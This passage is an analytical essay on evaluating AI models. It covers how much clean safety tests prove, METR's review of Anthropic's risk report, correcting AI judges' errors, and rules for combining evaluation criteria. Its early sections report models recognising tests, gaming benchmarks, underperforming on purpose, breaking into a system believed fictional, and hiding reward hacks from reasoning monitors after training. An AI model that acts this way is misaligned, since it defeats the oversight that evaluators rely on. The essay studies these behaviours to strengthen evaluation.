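After a pass, we multiply the odds that the model is safe by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose a safe model always passes, and we start with a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, so the odds of safety are 9 to 1. How much 1,000 clean trials raise those odds depends on the kind of unsafe model we are worried about.

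| How often the unsafe model misbehaves | Its chance of passing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 0.004% | 23,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 37% | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 90% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| Often in real use, never in tests | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The same test provides overwhelming evidence against frequent misconduct but almost none against rare misconduct. In the last row, even a million clean trials would leave the 10% unchanged.

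Training can push a model towards the last row. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Training a model until it passes a benchmark makes a pass more likely whether or not the model is safe elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio may fall while the score improves.

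Running more tests helps only up to a limit if they share a weakness. Ten tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of about 59,000, provided that an unsafe model's results on them are independent. But if half of all unsafe models would recognise every test and behave well, an unsafe model has at least a 50% chance of passing all of them, so the combined ratio can't exceed 2 however many tests the evaluator adds.

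### Models that recognise tests

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers once had a better answer to the worry this raises. When Anthropic (2025) considered whether deception could have distorted the findings of its pilot risk report, it cited its models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

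Evaluators can look for signs in a model's writing that it recognises a test. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without misbehaving, but writes in 600 of them that it is probably in a test. If recognising a test affects its behaviour, only the other 400 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and they can't rule out a misbehaviour rate of up to 0.75%. That limit could be higher, because the model may have recognised some of the 400 as tests without writing so.

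Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that breaks into a company's system when it has good reason to think the company is fictional might not do so otherwise. The incidents did real harm, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would treat a company it knew to be real. They also show that testers cannot safely assume nothing is at stake just because they have told the model so.

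A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could pass by doing badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A low score in that assessment is reassuring only if a model with the dangerous abilities would probably have scored higher.

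### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can accept a conclusion but doubt the tests behind it. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

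Suppose, for illustration, that a model's limited capabilities leave a 2% chance that it is dangerous, and that the alignment tests have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A pass lowers the 2% to 1.8%, so the risk is low, but the tests have contributed almost nothing. If a more capable successor starts at 20%, the same tests would lower this only to 18.5%, while tests with a ratio of 20 would lower it to 1.2%. A judgment that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited therefore has to be re-established for each stronger model.

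Anthropic combined tests with other evidence to support its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment was "very unlikely". It cited experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judged that each of these made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, as the ten tests did, but only if they would not all fail together. Earlier models may also have had misalignment that the tests can't detect, in which case a good record with those models and a good result for the current one would be misleading for the same reason. Evidence from adversarial training may be more independent, because researchers who have deliberately made a model misaligned know what a good assessment should find. But misalignment that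 arises by accident may look different from misalignment that researchers construct.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not search for misconduct that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

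METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect real misalignment. Evaluation awareness may have weakened that ability. An unsafe model is less likely to pass a more sensitive assessment, which makes the likelihood ratio higher. A developer who wants a pass to count for more should therefore publish evidence of the assessment's sensitivity.

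### When training changes what a detector can see

Many detectors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, since a model that plans a shortcut there is easy to catch. How much such a detector misses can change during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is a kind of shortcut in which a model earns a good grade in training without doing the task as intended.

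Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's report. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

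The table applies these percentages to an initial 1,000 shortcuts, assuming signs of hacking in the solutions reasonably indicate how many shortcuts the model took.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Share not mentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The model was taking 26% more shortcuts, and four times as many went unmentioned in its reasoning. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would instead have reported a 61% fall, and one who correctly counted every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 10% fall.

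The false negative rate more than tripled for a detector that finds only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning. Correcting the count with the detector's original error rate would still have given too low a total. If the evaluator had assumed that the reasoning still mentioned 88.8% of shortcuts, they would have estimated 902 shortcuts from the 801 mentions, but there were 1,260.

The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view. The size of the effect may differ in larger models, but the case is good evidence that an evaluator has to remeasure a detector's error rates after further training, even if the detector has not changed. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

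### Correcting for an AI judge's errors

People can't read millions of outputs, so evaluators often have an AI model judge them, then report the share it marks as bad. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a miscalibrated judge biases rankings and reported improvements. If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can use simple algebra to remove much of the bias from the reported share.

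Let r be the true share of bad outputs, s the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, and f its false positive rate. The judge marks a share sr of all outputs correctly as bad and a share f(1 − r) wrongly. The observed rate is the sum of the two, and solving for r gives:

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge marks 300 of 10,000 outputs as bad, and people grade a sample and find that the judge catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly marks 2% of good ones. The corrected rate of bad outputs is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1.3%, less than half the observed 3%. About 103 of the 300 marked outputs are actually bad, and the judge missed about 26 others.

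The correction gives wrong results if the judge's error rates differ by task and the evaluator uses their average. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations and 1% of coding tasks. The judge catches 80% of the bad outputs in each, but it wrongly flags 1% of good conversations and 3% of good coding outputs.

| | Observed rate | Corrected with the average f of 2% | Corrected with the task's own f |
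|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.8% | −0.3% | 1.0% |
| Coding tasks | 3.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The average correction gives the right overall rate for an equal mix because the two errors cancel. But it makes the model appear to misbehave only when coding, and a developer might spend months trying to fix a difference that comes only from the judge. The overall rate is also wrong for any other mix. If 90% of the outputs come from coding, the average correction gives 2.0%, twice the true rate.

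The negative rate suggests that the assumed false positive rate is too high for conversations. An evaluator who rounds it up to zero and reports no misbehaviour discards this evidence.

The remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each task, but the errors may also differ in important ways within a task. Fedorova and colleagues corrected confidence scores using both topics and features of a model's reasoning, and they tried the same approach on detecting unsafe responses. Adding groups based on reasoning features lowered the Brier score there too, which suggests that a detector's errors can depend on how the model reasoned as well as on the subject.

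Even a correct formula helps little when misconduct is very rare. The detector that catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag 1.0094% of all outputs if 1 in 10,000 is bad, and 1% if none are. An evaluator who measured the false positive rate on 10,000 good outputs would know it only to within about 0.2 percentage points. The observed share of flagged outputs would therefore be consistent with any rate of misconduct from zero to about 1 in 450.

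A better method is to have people check the flagged outputs, which removes the false positives directly. If they confirm 95 bad outputs among a million, and the detector catches 95% of bad outputs, the true number is about 100. If it catches only 63%, as it did when most sabotage was subtle, the true number is about 151. The estimate still depends on how closely the constructed examples resemble real ones, and checking more flags can't reduce that uncertainty.

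## Combining several criteria into one verdict

A hospital choosing an AI model to buy may have results for accuracy, calibration, errors in each language and rare misconduct. If a different model leads on each measure, the hospital needs a rule for choosing among them. It could compare the total harm from each model's errors, but only if people agree on how much harm each error does.

### Four rules applied to the same results

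Suppose three models have these results. The application discards some correct answers, and the last row is the difference between two languages in the share it discards.

| | Model R | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% | 72% |
| Calibration error in the worse language (points) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap in false negative rates (points) | 14 | 8 | 12 |

Three common rules pick three different winners, and a fourth picks none.

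| Rule | How the evaluator applies it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Subtract errors and gaps from 100, then weight all three results equally | R, with 90 (S has 89 and T has 86) |
| Minimum standards | Accuracy of at least 75%, calibration error of at most 6, gap of at most 10 | S, the only model that passes |
| Strict priority | Calibration first, then accuracy, then the gap | T |
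| Published profile | Report all three results without an overall score | None |

In a weighted average, a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that most benchmarks rank models this way, following what an earlier paper called "unspoken utilitarian principles". The result depends on the weights, and S would win if calibration counted double. It also depends on the scales. If the evaluator rescales each measure so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, the averages become 33 for R, 66 for S and 44 for T. R falls from first to last without any change in its results. On the original scale, accuracy had the most influence because it varied the most.

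Minimum standards treat some claims as rights that limit trade-offs. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints, which we may not cross even to do more good overall. Several models can meet the standards, so we need a second rule to choose among them. According to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022), research on fair machine learning usually combines the two by seeking the best performance within a fairness limit.

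A fixed limit also means that small measurement errors can change the verdict. Suppose S's gap of 8 points comes from 500 correct answers in each language, and the application discards about a fifth of them. The true gap could then be from about 3 to 13 points, so S may not meet the limit of 10. With 5,000 correct answers in each language, the range would be about 6.4 to 9.6, and S would pass.

Strict priority suits values that should never be traded for lesser ones, as when John Rawls put basic liberties ahead of economic gains. It is an extreme rule for choosing models, because T would still win even if S were 99% accurate. Later criteria matter only when models tie on the first, which rarely happens with precise measurements. The evaluator could treat calibration errors within five points of each other as a tie and let accuracy decide. But then R beats S on accuracy, S beats T on accuracy,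 and T beats R on calibration, so there is no winner.

A published profile fits pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and no common unit for comparing them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) draws on a related argument that the political scientist Charles Lindblom made in 1959. Lindblom argued that we can't usefully rank values in the abstract, because how much we want of one depends on how much of another we would have to give up. We discover our priorities by choosing between actual options. His argument counts against both strict priority and weights set without looking at examples.

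A profile can rule out a model that does worse than another on every measure, but none of these three models does, so a hospital given only a profile still has to choose among them. Leaving the choice to the hospital is reasonable if it knows its own needs better than the evaluator does.

### When measures vote

Voting does not require a common scale. Each measure ranks the models, and one model beats another if it ranks higher on more measures. In the example, S ranks above R on calibration and the gap, and above T on accuracy and the gap. T ranks above R on calibration and the gap. Voting therefore puts R last, although R has the highest average.

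Voting can fail to produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give a real example from questions on formal logic, where shorter times and outputs count as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

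GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These models are old, but the same cycle can arise with any three models.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no other way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three models and two measures, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

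- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete overall ranking without cycles.
- If every measure places one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single measure always determines the overall order.
- The order of two models depends only on how each measure orders those two, so other models make no difference.

Strict priority violates the fourth condition, because calibration alone decides the order of any two models that differ on it. A profile provides no overall ranking. Weighted averages and minimum standards use the scores themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but the averages need meaningful scales and the standards need meaningful limits.

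The popular method of averaging each model's ranks on the different measures breaks the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way on questions about world history, and Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved above Claude. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. They found reversals like this in 44 of 57 subjects.

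### When voting works

Arrow's first condition demands a rule that can handle any combination of rankings, but real measures tend to follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues studied three restrictions on the rankings, each of which guarantees that majority voting meets the other four conditions:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line so that each measure's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model.
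- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two parts, and every measure places one part entirely above the other. Measures may differ on which part is higher.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees also require an odd number of measures. The results for R, S and T are single-peaked if the models are arranged in that order, since R has the highest accuracy, S the smallest gap and T the best calibration.

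The team tested how often the restrictions hold on HELM MMLU, a collection of language models' results on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They combined 83 sets of models, 60 of them random, with all 42 ways of choosing three to six measures from a list of six and with two rules for breaking ties, for a total of 6,972 settings. The main results cover the 3,486 settings that break ties alphabetically. The rankings in every subject were single-peaked in 40.9% of these settings, group-separable in 34.7%, and distance-restricted in 13.2%. At least one restriction held in every subject in 46.5% of them.

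Voting can also work when no restriction holds. Majority voting on each subject separately gave a coherent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. This is weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because four of the six measures are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the key. The table shows the results for three measures at a time.

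| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

In the middle row, the two accuracy measures probably agree on most pairs of models and outvote the third. The ranking is coherent, but mostly because it follows accuracy. Combining accuracy, calibration and error-rate balance would probably give a result closer to the last row, though the study tested neither calibration nor fairness between groups.

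If voting produces no coherent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from this shortlist according to the application's priorities. Of 80 data sets from another collection, OpenML, only four met any of the restrictions. But 40 had a coherent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

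This is a sensible way to narrow the field, but a vote ignores the size of each difference. R's 14-point lead over S in accuracy counts the same as a lead of a tenth of a point would. Giving each measure one vote also weights them equally, which needs a justification like any other choice of weights.

### Weighting questions by their effects

The same problem arises within a benchmark, since an ordinary average gives every question equal weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate what the weights should be if developers will work to raise whatever score the evaluator publishes. For a single question, the best weight is

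v = w × x / (x + rs)

where w is the value to society of better performance, x is how readily effort improves performance, s is the variance in results that effort doesn't control, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Suppose w and r are both 1. A question with x = 4 and s = 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with x = 1 and s = 4 gets 0.2. For many questions at once, the formula also takes account of training that improves several of them together.

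The team then estimated these quantities for existing benchmark questions. For value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks in which they wanted AI to help or take over. On this measure, each of the 52 maths questions in the comparison did worse than at least one general-knowledge question. They estimated improvability using a family of models with 4 billion parameters. For half of the questions, training on example answers was the way to improve performance that needed the fewest resources. They estimated variance by training a much smaller model eight times. After allowing for difficulty, results on HellaSwag, which asks models to complete a description of a situation, varied about three times as much as results on MMLU.

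Maths has a low value because of who took the survey. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out students, scientists, consumers and effects on safety. They also have not combined their estimates into a final set of weights, and their models are far smaller than leading ones. Evaluators can use the audit to find questions that deserve a second look, but not yet to decide how much each should count.

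Their formula sets weights to guide developers, and those weights can be wrong for a buyer like the hospital. If no effort can improve performance on a question, x is zero and so is the weight, because rewarding progress there would achieve nothing. But the answers to that question might still show which of two existing models gives dangerous advice.

### Whether the model is the right thing to judge

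All of these rules base the verdict on a model's test results. Narayanan argues that this is usually a mistake for systems that make decisions about people. What happens to someone depends on the whole institution, including its aims, its staff and whether people can appeal, and depends little on the algorithm's statistical properties, so calling the algorithm itself fair or unfair is a category error.

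In one of Narayanan's examples, judges in Kentucky used risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases increased similarly for Black and white defendants. Nobody could have predicted the overall racial gap from the scores' error rates.

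Equal error rates can also distract from a more basic objection. Even if COMPAS had made errors equally often for Black and white defendants, we could still ask whether a court should jail people for crimes they have not committed. Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring software, which sellers advertise as having passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no seller that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one tool gave the same video of a candidate a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background.

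Narayanan concludes that fairness measures can help diagnose a problem but should never be constraints that a system must satisfy. This position would rule out minimum standards for error rates. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, reaches a related conclusion, that researchers should study how automated decisions change people's welfare. Kasy objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as a company's profits.

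It is best to judge both the model and the institution that uses it. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) proposes replacing the search for one fairness criterion with separate questions about predictions and about how an institution uses them to allocate benefits. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone give developers a further reason to concentrate on the model. In their summary of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, they warn that developers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. They see the quality of the predictions as the developers' particular responsibility.

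This reply is persuasive because a fault in the model limits what any institution can do. If a model's confidence is uninformative in Tamil, a good appeals process won't help a nurse decide which answers to check. One model may also serve thousands of institutions, and only the developer can fix the fault for all of them. Narayanan's argument explicitly concerns decision-making systems, and it has less force when someone acts on a chatbot's answer with no institution in between. But the Kentucky case is a good reason for the hospital to try out a model with its own staff before relying on benchmark results.

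### What standards and laws say

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds no shared framework for measuring or comparing trade-offs between properties such as safety, fairness and privacy. It describes Kemmerzell and Schreiner's study of image classifiers, in which a technique for protecting privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points and reduced fairness. None of the methods they tried improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together. When Cecchini and colleagues compared 11 language models, GPT-4 led on accuracy and robustness, but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output.

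Unlike the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, the trade-offs in these results come from particular methods, and a better method might avoid them.

In a survey reported in the AI Index, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, had influenced their practices, and 33% named NIST's risk framework. The report also refers to the EU's AI Act. Stanford HAI found not even the beginnings of a shared framework, which suggests that none of these three specifies which measure prevails when measures conflict. That finding is not based on a legal survey, however, and a narrower law might set a criterion for one kind of decision, such as hiring or lending. Organisations that follow a general standard will probably have to make and defend the choice themselves.

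### Who should choose, and when

In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024) points out that different criteria reflect the interests of different people, such as those who use a score and those who are scored. Choosing a criterion therefore partly means choosing whose interests come first.

Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in the result. Haupt and colleagues note that developers already select which benchmarks to enter and which scores to disclose. Independent evaluators have less reason to favour a particular model, but their expertise in measurement doesn't tell them how much a missing answer matters to a Tamil speaker. Regulators have the authority to settle such questions for the public, though one rule may not suit every use. Affected users know what is at stake for them, and researchers have found ways to ask them. Raghavan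 describes experiments on what non-experts consider fair, as well as a tool that lets people explore the trade-offs between measures. But if users decide by vote, speakers of a widely used language can outvote everyone else.

Regulators should set minimum standards where errors can do serious harm, especially to people who can't choose another model, such as hospital patients. Users or their representatives should decide how to weigh whatever the standards leave open. Evaluators can then turn these decisions into tests. Developers should share what they know about the model's weaknesses but should not choose the rule for judging their own product. Raghavan observes that governments can settle disagreements about fairness democratically, while it is less clear how a private company should. A company that makes the choice should at least publish its decision and the reasons for it.

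The evaluator should fix the measures, groups, sample sizes, limits and tie-breaking rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, as with the costs of errors, each developer could argue for whichever rule favours its own model. A developer could also pick a measure on which its model did better by luck. Suppose two models are equally good and a developer compares them on ten unrelated measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a clear advantage for the developer's model by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. In the AI Index's example of good practice, a team sets its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch.

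Lindblom's argument seems to count against settling the rule before anyone tests the new models, since people may not know their priorities until they see real options. But they can first practise on last year's models or on invented results like those of R, S and T. Publishing the rule early also lets developers train their models to satisfy it, so the evaluator should keep the test questions secret.

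No list of tests covers everything, and the results may reveal a serious harm that the rule didn't cover. If so, the evaluator should report the verdict under the original rule, explain what the rule left out, and give the revised verdict separately, so that readers can judge whether the change was justified.
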